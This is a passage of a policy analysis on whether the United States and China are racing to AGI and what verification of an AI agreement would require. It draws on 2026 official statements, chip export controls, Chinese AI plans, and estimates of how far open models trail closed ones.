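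Other Americans reject the race for different reasons. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the collection, thinks most of the danger comes from a long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can easily misjudge each other. She argues that AGI could improve prediction and reduce misunderstandings, so reaching it sooner might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks the danger is the speed itself, because competition leads companies and governments to cut corners on safety. Some politicians who take superintelligence very seriously want nobody to build it. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* quotes Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman, calling on Congress in November 2026 to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence.

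A simple game in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's paper helps show how doubts about decisiveness can change what verification achieves. In the version that supports racing, each state scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. So each state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Even if inspectors could prove that the rival was holding back, the state would still want to race, and only a penalty would stop it.

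The two philosophers then lower the score for a mutual race to 1, because of the risk of catastrophe, and the lone racer's score to 3, because that state may not gain a decisive advantage. They stress that only the order of the scores matters. With these scores, a state now does equally well by racing or holding back if its rival holds back, but it still does better by racing if its rival races, so the case for restraint is weak.

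Slightly more doubt about decisiveness would make verification useful. If the lone racer scored 2.5, each state would do best to hold back as long as it was at least two-thirds sure that the other was doing the same. Inspectors could help provide that confidence. American beliefs about decisiveness therefore affect both how good the inspectors must be and whether reassurance about China would be enough or the United States would itself need deterring.

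### What officials said in 2026

On 20 November 2026, after returning from a meeting with Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, The Epoch Times). SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's name for AI in general. Yeni Şafak's *Trump rejects AI slowdown, says 'whoever wins AI wins'* reports that he said almost the same thing before Xi's visit to Washington in September, when he rejected calls from AI executives to slow down.

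The slogan doesn't specify what the winner gains. A day before the November remark, Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that SI was the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution and was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth", according to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). That sounds much more like electricity than like a disarming first strike. He also told Fox News that he could accept reasonable regulation, but he objected on economic grounds to regulation that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value".

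Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has come closest to claiming that AI will be decisive. "There is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this," he said on 8 September, adding that nothing else would matter if China were to "pull away". The Straits Times' *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* suggests that he was partly addressing Americans who object to data centres near their homes, which gave him a reason to exaggerate. Officials and companies also invoke the race to argue against regulation, as Abiri (2025) documents in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, so such statements are weak evidence of what they privately expect.

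By November Bessent was making a narrower argument, which even someone who thought AI would never be decisive could accept. He told CNBC that the United States "must stay ahead" because hackers were using Chinese models and the best defence was for American companies to remain at the frontier. Ten days earlier, he had said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

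Bessent also announced that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions. VOA notes that this agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. Bessent insisted that it was unrelated to the competition, so it doesn't show whether Washington would accept limits on its lead. Trump's comments after his September meeting with Xi are better evidence. Antena 3's *SUA și China nu vor colabora pentru dezvoltarea AI* reports that he accused China of wanting to halt American progress and said that a leader does not open up reciprocal access. He was ruling out a merger of the two countries' AI efforts, but the same reasoning would count against letting Chinese inspectors into American data centres.

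### What the chip sales suggest

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since 2022, which is consistent with fearing a decisive Chinese lead. But in 2026 it was also licensing sales of Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as the most advanced chip China could buy. A government that believed nothing would matter if China pulled ahead would presumably hesitate to sell chips this capable. The H200 does arithmetic about as fast as the H100 and has more memory, so by the earlier estimate, 10,000 of them could carry out a training run of 10²⁵ operations in about a month.

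Officials could allow the sales and still believe that advanced AI could be decisive. They may think that a second-tier chip cannot help China catch up while American companies have better ones. They may expect AI to become decisive only years from now, when today's chips will be obsolete. Or they may think they have little choice, because China controls rare-earth exports that American industry needs. The Atlantic Council's *Dispatch from Beijing*, written in late 2025, describes the White House scrambling to ease tensions after China tightened controls on those exports.

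The sales may have made little difference in practice. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent on a "paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers as China tries to develop its own chips. But the licences show that the administration was willing to sell, which fits better with an unsettled belief than with a firm expectation of decisive advantage.

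The government has also been divided over chips. Bessent had spoken of differences between his department and Commerce over the restrictions, then played them down on 20 November. On 16 November, Commerce had tightened the rules again, including for chips in overseas data centres that Chinese companies rent. According to the Atlantic Council's dispatch, Chinese officials had come to see Trump and Bessent as the "good cops" and Commerce as the usual source of unwelcome surprises. We can't infer from this how large a loss each department expects, but nor can we infer a single American estimate of the stakes from the chip rules.

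Public spending is harder to interpret. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that there was not yet a race to AGI, partly because governments were putting relatively little money into frontier AI. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the Manhattan Project took 0.4 percent of US GDP, but that large companies are already financing several projects of that kind. A government that believed AI could give it a decisive advantage might still see no need to pay for what companies were building anyway.

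### Export controls as insurance

The United States can restrict chip exports without China's consent if it has enough control over the supply chain and help from a few allies, whereas an inspection agreement requires China to let inspectors in. Export controls make a large hidden cluster harder to build whether or not there is an agreement, so they are a kind of insurance for a government that fears a decisive Chinese lead and does not trust Beijing. The commission that wanted a Manhattan Project for AGI also asked Congress for more enforcement staff and a task force on limiting China's access to advanced technology.

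Export controls on chips reduce American companies' sales, may lead China to retaliate, and give Chinese companies more reason to build their own chips, which weakens the policy over time. The controls also provide little information, because stopping a shipment doesn't show what China is doing with the chips it already has.

An agreement could also use export controls as a penalty. Brundage suggests making access to next-generation chips conditional on meeting agreed safety and security standards, and ending exports to any country that breaks them. That would raise C, what a state loses if it is caught. But China has ordered few H200s, so threatening to stop selling them would have little effect. Washington would have to offer better chips to make the threat effective, and China could use those chips to build a more dangerous hidden cluster.

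Good insurance, such as export controls, would not necessarily make the United States less demanding about inspections either. The state that expects a loss of 1,000 needs a detection probability of 0.95. If export controls halved that loss, it would need only 0.90. But the controls would also make the state safer without an agreement, so it might value the agreement less. If that value fell from 10 to 5, the required probability would return to 0.95.

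## China's official framing of AI as an engine of economic development

The Chinese government's published plans for AI set out mostly economic aims. Officials want AI used in factories, hospitals and government offices, and they have set deadlines for adoption. Analysts disagree about whether economic development is what China's leaders care about most. Some argue that Beijing is also pursuing AGI, and the Five-Year Plan of March 2026 gave them better evidence for this.

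### The 2017 plan

In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which aimed to make China the "world's primary AI innovation centre" by 2030 (Chatham House, *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO*, 2026). Human-level AI was not the main concern. In early 2025, the newsletter ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer and a sceptic over whether China was racing to AGI. The sceptic pointed out that Beijing's priorities after 2017 were facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and industrial automation. The government spent only $300 million on a much-publicised "AI megaproject", which funded dozens of small research projects.

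In 2018, Xi Jinping was already telling the Politburo, the Communist Party's two dozen or so most senior leaders, that AI was a "key strategic lever" in global technological competition. In the same sentence, he called it a resource for upgrading industry and raising productivity. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, an October 2025 article from the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, quotes the remarks.

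### One term with two meanings

The Chinese term for AGI is 通用人工智能. The first two characters mean "general-purpose" or "in common use", and the last four mean "artificial intelligence". English speakers can distinguish AGI, which suggests a machine as capable as a person, from general-purpose AI, which could just be a program that translates, writes code and answers questions. Chinese writers use the same six characters for both.

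The term appears in a line of the 2017 plan about research on mathematical models and theory. Jamestown quotes that line as early evidence of interest in AGI, although it also writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using the term. Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab is more cautious, and thinks in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* that the term could safely be read as general-purpose AI in 2017.

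The ambiguity became important in April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, when the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能 and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. ChinaTalk's believer took this as a sign of long-term AGI ambitions, reasoning that everyone was talking about human-level AI at the time, so the leaders must have discussed it. The sceptic replied that party media usually clarify important announcements afterwards. A couple of months later, an opinion article in the *People's Daily*, the party's newspaper, referred to the meeting and explained how 通用人工智能 differed from specialised AI. It described systems that could do several kinds of task and were still at an early stage, and did not mention machines that could outthink people.

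The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology also seems to have meant something modest by 通用人工智能. It made the technology a priority in a funding round, alongside the metaverse, humanoid robots and brain-computer interfaces. The projects aimed to build data centres with 1,024 AI chips by 2025. Even if those chips were as fast as H100s, one such data centre would need about nine months to complete a training run of 10²⁵ operations. The ministry would probably have asked for more chips if it had been in a hurry to build human-level AI.

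### The 2025 Politburo session and AI Plus

Xi led another Politburo session on AI in April 2025, three months after the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised the industry with its R1 model. He asked for progress in basic theory, hardware and software under China's own control, and closer links between AI research and industry.

Xi urged his colleagues to 占领先机、赢得优势, roughly "take the initiative and win the advantage". Jamestown translates this as "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", which sounds a lot like the American case for racing, but the word "decisive" comes from the translation. Further on, Jamestown translates the same words as "gaining the upper hand and securing an advantage". Xi clearly wanted China to be ahead, but he did not say that a country left behind could never recover.

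The passages Jamestown quotes from the session do not mention AGI, but the leaders may still have heard about it. Qian reports that the expert who briefed them was Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University who uses AGI to mean a machine that can cope with its physical and social surroundings, not only process data.

In August 2025 the State Council published its "opinions" on AI Plus, a programme to spread the use of AI in six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, government and international cooperation. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, analyses the text in *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*. The State Council wants AI devices, agents and applications to reach a "penetration rate" above 70 percent by 2027 and above 90 percent by 2030. It wants China to have an "intelligent economy and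 intelligent society" by 2035. In one sentence, it also asks officials to assess the risk of job losses from AI.

The State Council left AGI out of the document. Gong Ke, who runs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, pointed this out at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. "You cannot find any words talking about AGI," he said, according to the rough transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China's "AI+" Policy*. He said the same of chips, but added that the government understood the importance of both and had chosen to emphasise adoption. Sheehan likewise finds little in the document about frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, although it makes fairly vague suggestions on computing capacity. The document focuses mostly on what China could do with roughly the AI it already had.

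Nobody can measure a 70 percent penetration rate very precisely, but Sheehan thinks this hardly matters. He describes plans like AI Plus as "call-and-response". The leadership announces a priority, and local officials, companies and universities do what they can to be seen advancing it. Officials expect better appraisals and faster promotion in return. After the 2017 plan, for example, one Nanjing development zone put 8 billion yuan into an AI investment fund. A mayor reading the 2025 document, which omits AGI, would learn that Beijing rewards putting AI into hospitals but would find no similar encouragement to build a human-level machine. The response may be weaker this time, though, because many local governments are short of money.

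### AGI in the Five-Year Plan

The 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets national priorities for 2026 to 2030, mentions 通用人工智能, which Qian translates as AGI. In Qian's translation, the government promises to encourage work on several kinds of AI, including agents and robots, and to "explore pathways toward the development of Artificial General Intelligence". The next sentence promotes general-purpose large models (通用大模型) and models for particular industries. Qian argues that the planners must now mean AGI by 通用人工智能, because they list general-purpose models separately.

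That inference is reasonable but not certain. The planners might have wanted a broad term for general-purpose AI, with large models as only one way to build it. The passage also sets no date for AGI and no measure of progress towards it, and the plan's executive summary does not mention AGI. Qian calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled". ChinaTalk defines being AGI-pilled as believing that AI able to surpass people at essentially all cognitive work is likely within years rather than decades, and that this justifies large-scale investment.

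In 2023 Beijing's city government published measures for "exploring new paths toward AGI", including robots and systems modelled on the brain. The national plan took up a similar idea three years later, which suggests that people who wanted to work on AGI had gained some influence over the central planners.

### The case that AGI is already central

Five months before the Five-Year Plan appeared, Jamestown argued that China's strategy is to pursue both breakthroughs in general AI and the spread of AI through the economy. Widespread use brings in money and public support, while breakthroughs make China less dependent on foreign technology. On this view, a government that talks constantly about factories may be just as serious about AGI. This is a good reason not to treat the wording of AI Plus as proof that Beijing has no interest in AGI.

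Some of Jamestown's best evidence is local. The Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence opened in 2020, with support from the city and two national ministries, to work on agents with core human cognitive abilities. Anhui province adopted a three-year plan for general AI and co-hosted a competition for more than 300 teams, some of which could win provincial subsidies worth millions of dollars. The Chinese Academy of Sciences set up a software centre for AGI in 2024, and in 2025 Shanghai invited proposals in five subfields, including robotics and brain-inspired AI. Governments paid for these projects, so they are more than slogans. But ChinaTalk's sceptic had examined local programmes in Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong in detail and found that they emphasised healthcare, government services, city management and self-driving cars.

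The national evidence is less convincing. At a June 2025 meeting, the industry ministry told its units to plan general-purpose and industry-specific large models together. Jamestown concludes that AGI had become part of national industrial strategy. But the ministry's term was 通用大模型 (general-purpose large models), which Qian distinguishes from AGI. If Qian is right, the meeting was about large models for industry. If the terms mean much the same thing, the Five-Year Plan is weaker evidence about AGI than Qian thinks. Jamestown also quotes AI Plus on scientific models, agents and companies built around AI, but none of those passages uses the term AGI, and Jamestown itself calls the capabilities "AGI-adjacent".

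Even if Jamestown is right that China's leaders want AGI very much, they might want it because they expect it to raise productivity, or so that China never has to rent it from an American company. Neither motive requires them to believe that the first country to build AGI could dominate the rest. A strong desire for AGI is therefore compatible with a wide range of values for L, the loss if a rival secretly built it first.

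Gao Wen, who heads the research institute Pengcheng Laboratory and once briefed Xi on AI, came closer to the American view. In February 2025 he wrote in the *People's Daily* that the world was passing from weak to strong AI, and called AI the "strategic commanding height in great power competition". The phrase implies that rivals will fight over AI and that the loser will be worse off, but not that the loser could never recover.

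Chinese officials also expect AI to change warfare. Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, told a UN meeting in June 2026 that the military use of AI had become an irreversible trend, according to a summary from Fudan University (2026). An army could agree and still expect only better drones and faster planning. Military interest raises the loss from a rival's hidden computing cluster beyond the economic damage, because a better model might help the rival's forces as well as its firms. It is much harder to tell from diplomats' statements at the UN whether Chinese commanders think a better model would give a decisive military advantage.

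### What companies and scientists want

Some Chinese companies are far more explicit about AGI than the government. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, says, "Our destination is AGI." Yang Zhilin, who runs Moonshot AI, called AGI the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, described AGI in early 2025 as his company's ultimate goal, and by September he was calling AGI a certainty and artificial superintelligence the ultimate goal. Others are less enthusiastic. Robin Li of Baidu said in the same period that the best AI was far from AGI, and Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, thinks China should concentrate on practical problems.

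Wu's reason for wanting AGI was economic. He expected it to have more than 80 percent of human capabilities and noted that wages make up half of global GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. If AGI earned wages in proportion to those capabilities, the industry would be worth about 40 percent of world output. The calculation is crude, but it shows that someone can see AI as an economic technology and still think the stakes are enormous. The economic view does make it less likely that anyone could capture all that value with one secret training run, because the model would have to be used in millions of workplaces, where rivals could see it.

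Many Chinese scientists disagree with American labs about how to reach AGI. American labs increasingly expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI writes the code and does the research for its own successor. Chinese researchers, Qian finds, more often think that a machine must learn by acting in the physical world. It would first build a model of how the world behaves, then test that model with a robot body and use the results to improve itself. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University, who pioneered this research in China in the 1980s, expects AI to learn first from people, then from a virtual world and finally from the physical one. There is no consensus, since DeepSeek shows little interest in robots and Z.ai, another leading lab, treats coding agents as central.

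This theory would make a hidden cluster less frightening. Its owner would also need robots, factories to build them and probably years of trial and error, so others would have more to detect and more time to respond. But Qian suspects a shortage of chips helped make the theory attractive. Chinese researchers have good reason to prefer a route that depends less on chips and more on China's manufacturing. If they could get all the chips they wanted, they might come to think more like the Americans.

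Chinese developers may also be doing the same work as American labs under a different name. In February 2026 the Chinese company MiniMax claimed that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. The state-backed Shanghai Innovation Institute had already reported that one of its systems found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. To Qian, both look like attempts at recursive self-improvement, though neither organisation used the term. The institute presented its research as a contribution to the government's AI adoption targets. A foreign analyst who searches Chinese documents for mentions of AGI could therefore miss work that an American lab would recognise as similar to its own.

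### ChinaTalk's debate, a year and a half later

In early 2025, ChinaTalk set out a debate between a believer and a sceptic about whether China had faith in AGI. It thought the sceptic had won, especially on government policy, and found no clear evidence that senior officials expected AGI soon. Spending also supported the sceptic's case. Alibaba planned to spend about $17.5 billion a year on computing infrastructure, while Amazon had spent $77.8 billion in 2024. China had added more than a million AI chips that year by some estimates, but had spread them over many small clusters. The believer blamed American export controls. The sceptic replied that a country that really believed in AGI would have concentrated the chips it had.

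Some of this now looks dated. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model strong enough to alarm American policymakers. A host of ChinaTalk said in *Kimi and Xi* that the model had shown the United States was not pulling further ahead. The Wire China, a business magazine, called it a misconception that Chinese labs were not focused on the frontier. It said the misconception arose because analysts saw Beijing's interest in economic growth and concluded that China as a whole was "not AGI-pilled".

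The Wire China is right about the labs, and ChinaTalk's believer had already quoted several of them on AGI. But a good model from Moonshot is weak evidence of what Xi believes, because companies would build better models for profit whatever the leadership thought about AGI. The believer's case about officials has become stronger for other reasons. The Five-Year Plan makes the 2023 *People's Daily* article a less reliable guide to what officials mean now. Xi also gave the opening speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, where he asked how people should get along with "thinking machines" and referred to the risk of losing control of AI. In DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the speech, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies calls it one of his most significant public interventions on AI.

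In early 2025 ChinaTalk said it could be a sign that China was racing if the government or major investors started "radically centralizing resources" and changed their tone in public. Their tone has since changed somewhat, but they do not seem to have centralised resources, at least openly, since Qian still describes Chinese work on AGI in 2026 as a movement from below, with no Manhattan Project behind it. The evidence on the government's actions therefore still favours those who doubt that China is racing, though less strongly than before.

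### Beijing's answer to calls for a slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay calling for a global slowdown in AI development. He also called for the United States to keep restricting chip sales to China because he thought a Chinese lead would be a "grave danger". When a journalist asked about the essay two days later, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance. The Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports this, along with an editorial in the state-run *Global Times* that called the essay a "Cold War playbook". In the quoted remarks, Guo neither accepts nor rejects a slowdown.

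At the same briefing, Guo promoted the spread of AI. He described an "open source and inclusive AI initiative" that Xi had just proposed to the BRICS group of emerging economies, according to the ministry's transcript, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*.

China gave a fuller official answer at the UN Security Council on 23 September, at a meeting where Amodei called for better ways of verifying AI agreements. In *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), the state news agency Xinhua reported that Ambassador Fu Cong asked countries to give development and security equal weight. He called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation against AI risks, and asked states to avoid an arms race in military AI and leave final decisions to humans. He also objected to exclusive technology blocs and said AI should not become a game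 for rich countries and rich people. In Xinhua's account, he did not mention AGI, a pause, a limit on development or verification.

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser and American representative, said rapid progress was "not a reason to pause", according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. So neither government supported a slowdown, though only Kratsios rejected one openly.

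Chinese commentators distrust the motives of those proposing a pause in frontier AI development. When Anthropic called for one in June, Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the company had reportedly filed days earlier to sell shares at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that the obvious question for Beijing is why it should cooperate on safety while the United States restricts its access to computing power.

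In the earlier formula, this objection concerns B, the value of the agreement, not p, the chance of detecting a violation. A slowdown that preserved an American lead and slowed China's growth might have zero or negative value to Beijing. If B were zero, China would need detection to be certain for as long as it saw any chance of harmful American cheating. If B were negative, even certain detection would not make the agreement worthwhile. Better verification technology would not help much until the terms of the agreement changed.

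Beijing's reaction is poor evidence of whether it sees AI mainly as a source of growth or expects it to be decisive. A country that depends on AI for growth would not want to slow it down, but a government that expected AI to be decisive would also object to a freeze that left it in second place.

One Chinese statement touched on verification. Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026) reports that on 30 August a social media account linked to the state broadcaster wrote that the United States must prove that its AI companies face the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before "substantive" talks can begin. The account cannot commit the government, but its post presents audits as something China could demand of American companies, and the United States could ask for the same in return.

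### How much the documents reveal

A published plan is meant to get officials and companies to act, so it is an imperfect guide to what its authors believe. Leaders might stress hospitals and factories because local governments can help with those, and discuss AGI elsewhere. Arcesati notes that before July 2026, Xi gave his richest speeches on AI to the Politburo, and outsiders saw only summaries.

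China's public focus on applications could also be a smokescreen for a secret AGI effort, a possibility Sheehan credits to another analyst, Julian Gewirtz. Sheehan cannot rule this out, but he doubts that such an effort is the main priority, because AI Plus directs scarce money, chips, talent and official attention towards applications and away from AGI. That argument is stronger than any count of how often the term "AGI" appears. It is weaker against a small secret project, which could use a modest share of the country's chips and still be large enough to worry Washington.

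Chinese ministries' statements about AI roughly reflect their different responsibilities. The industry ministry promotes AI in manufacturing, while the head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster development of systems to manage AI security risks. Responding to American accusations that Chinese developers had copied American models, the Commerce Ministry accused the United States of seeking a "monopoly of the AI industry". None of these statements includes a Chinese estimate of the loss from a hidden American computing cluster.

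What Beijing allows its companies to do may reveal more than its official framing. In July Xi repeated his support for open-source AI, which lets anyone download a model and run it. A government that expected its best models to bring a decisive advantage soon would hardly let companies give them away. The shortage of Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200, which Bessent mentioned in November, also suggests that Beijing is not desperate to reach some threshold first. Both choices have other explanations. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China argues in the DigiChina collection that free models could make other countries dependent on Chinese technology, and buying fewer American chips helps Chinese chipmakers grow. The leaders may also think that today's models are harmless to share but that later ones will not be.

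A decision to stop sharing models would therefore be worth watching, and Arcesati cites media reports that China may restrict foreign access to some of its open models. Such a restriction would still be hard to interpret, because she cannot tell whether officials are worried about unsafe models or about losing valuable know-how. Even a government that saw AI purely as an industry would have enough reason to protect its trade secrets.

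## Does a lead in AI last? Fast-following and diffusion

Chinese companies let anyone download many of their best models, so outsiders can measure how far these models trail American ones. The size of that gap affects how much verification a state needs, because a rival that gets a better model by cheating does more harm the longer it stays ahead.

### What a lead costs the other side

So far, L, the loss from undetected cheating, has been a number chosen for the example. It is roughly the monthly harm the rival's lead does to the other state, multiplied by the number of months the lead lasts. If the monthly harm is 5 and the lead lasts four months, the loss is 20. If the agreement is worth 10 and the chance of cheating is 0.2, as before, a state facing that loss can sign without inspectors. For the loss to reach 1,000 at the same monthly harm, the lead would have to last nearly 17 years.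 A four-month lead would cause that loss only if the monthly harm were 250.

Multiplying the monthly harm by the number of months no longer gives the total if the cheater can use its better model to do AI research and extend its lead. Suppose the lead does 5 units of harm in the first month and a tenth more each month after that.

| Lead | Total loss | Required p |
|---|---|---|
| 5 a month for four months | 20 | none |
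| 5 at first, shrinking by a fifth each month | 25 | none |
| 5 at first, growing by a tenth each month, for one year | 107 | 0.53 |
| The same, for two years | 442 | 0.89 |
| The same, for three years | 1,496 | 0.97 |

After four months, the loss from the growing lead is 23, hardly more than from the steady one, so a government might not be able to tell them apart until much later. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI progress in general. It derives a number, much like the reproduction number of an epidemic, that compares the strength of the feedback from AI to AI research with the rate at which further progress gets harder. When this number is above 1, each improvement leads to larger ones. An AI developer could pass 1 before anyone saw progress speed up, and progress could also be fast when the number is below 1.

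### How far behind the followers are

Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson of Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in May 2026 that the best open models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. They used Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open model available and found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than it.

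Their test favors the follower, because an open model counts as having caught up if it beats the older leader in only 5 percent of the statistical resamples. If the open model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months. The average gap of 8 points also suggests a longer lag. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), and at that rate gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

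The comparison is between open and closed models, but it is a reasonable guide to the gap between China and the United States because Chinese companies make most of the strongest open models and American companies make the leading closed ones.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found a similar lag in hacking, which matters more for military power. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open models with older American ones. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got only as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. Most of the open models AISI had tested in 2025 were six to ten months behind, so the gap had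 narrowed.

AISI warned against extending its results to other capabilities and said they did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed American models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. Tests of the next Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, gave some support for that caution. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that British and American government testers found it better than GLM-5.2 but far behind the leading American models at exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser. Models that trail by a few months on average can therefore trail by much longer in the capability a government fears most.

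### How followers catch up

A follower can learn much of what it needs from published papers, and a competitor's success shows which approaches are worth trying. This saves a lot of computing, because the follower need not repeat the experiments that failed. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10 percent of the computing OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. Most of the rest went into experiments.

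Methods also improve for everyone. By one estimate the economists use, the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. A company that waits a year could match today's leader with a third of the leader's computing, and chips get cheaper in the meantime. Researchers who change jobs take unpublished knowledge with them, such as which promising ideas failed. Some of them cross borders; Moonshot's Yang Zhilin, for example, did his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh.

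Followers can also use distillation, in which they send a stronger model many questions, keep the good answers and train their own model to produce similar ones. DeepSeek's 2025 paper on its R1 model shows how well this can work. A smaller open model made by Alibaba scored 47 percent on a mathematics competition after DeepSeek trained it by trial and error, and 72.6 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it on answers written by R1. DeepSeek was distilling its own model, but American developers have accused Chinese developers of distilling American models without permission.

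Epoch's data suggest that a follower can use far less computing than a leader. Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, with about 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. OpenAI's GPT-5, released less than six months earlier, scored only slightly higher and took about eleven times as many operations, though Epoch labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative. By these estimates, a treaty capping training runs at 10²⁵ operations would have banned GPT-5 and allowed Kimi K2.5. The cap would therefore hold back the first company to reach a given ability more than the companies that came after it.

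All these methods work less well against a hidden cluster. A secret project would publish nothing and would not sell access to its model, so nobody could distil it. Its staff would probably not be free to leave for a foreign competitor. Other states could still use espionage or discover the same techniques independently. But the four-month lag describes companies that sell their models openly, so a state that secretly broke an agreement might stay ahead for longer.

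### Ding's case for diffusion

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries usually do not become powerful by being first, which would weaken one reason to think a short lead matters. He disputes the view that a country rises by dominating a fast-growing new industry early, earning monopoly profits and overtaking its rivals. He thinks more of the gain comes from general-purpose technologies, and that it goes to the country that spreads them most widely through its economy. This takes decades and requires large numbers of ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology to local uses, not just a few brilliant inventors.

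Ding tests this on three industrial revolutions. He gives more weight to the spread of iron machinery across many trades in explaining Britain's early lead than to the cotton mills and famous inventors often credited for it. Britain's unusually large supply of skilled mechanics made that spread possible. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy. Ding credits machine tools, which American factories used to make interchangeable parts for products from sewing machines to bicycles. American colleges also trained large numbers of mechanical engineers.

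The third case is Japan, which came to dominate consumer electronics and important parts of the semiconductor industry in the 1980s. Many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because American businesses were better at putting computers to use, helped by the growth of computer science in American universities.

If AI follows this pattern, a hidden cluster that puts a state a few months ahead would do little to increase its national power. The other state would have decades to respond, and the number of engineers it trained would matter more than which country had the better model at the time.

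But Ding's evidence comes from three cases and concerns economic leadership, not war. A weapon could matter long before the technology behind it had spread through the economy, as the atomic bomb did. In a 2023 article, *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe use the example of electricity to argue that general-purpose technologies change warfare slowly as well. Ding's theory also depends on a shortage of skilled people, and AI that could do an engineer's work might supply the skills needed for its own spread. This objection is harder to answer from history, because earlier technologies such as the electric motor could not do that.

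### How much AI the two countries use

Ding has also argued that China is much better at inventing technology than at spreading it, a weakness that the AI Plus programme seems designed to correct. The usual statistics do not show which country is ahead in adoption, because the American ones count firms and the Chinese ones count people. In mid-2025, about 9 percent of American firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The figure was about 18 percent by the end of the year, but the bureau had by then broadened its question to cover any business function. The China Internet Network Information Center reported 515 million users of generative AI in June 2025, or 36.5 percent of the population. Neither country's figures measure how much each firm or person uses AI.

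Using AI does not guarantee economic gain either. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. If firms have gained this little from AI overall, being a few months behind the best model has probably not hurt them much. This fits Ding's view, but it would also fit the early years of a technology that later became decisive.

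### What the lags leave out

Epoch and AISI can compare only the models they can test. Edwards and Emberson acknowledge that leading companies sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, which would make the true gap larger than their estimate. If an American company used a model internally for three months before release and a Chinese company released its own at once, a measured lag of four months would be a true lag of seven. But Chinese companies may hold models back too, and the error is only the difference between the two delays. Edwards and Emberson add that open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, plausibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones.

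A country could also match a rival's model and still have much less AI at work, because it has fewer chips to run the model on. With a tenth of the rival's chips, it could run a tenth as many copies to write software or look for flaws in the rival's networks.

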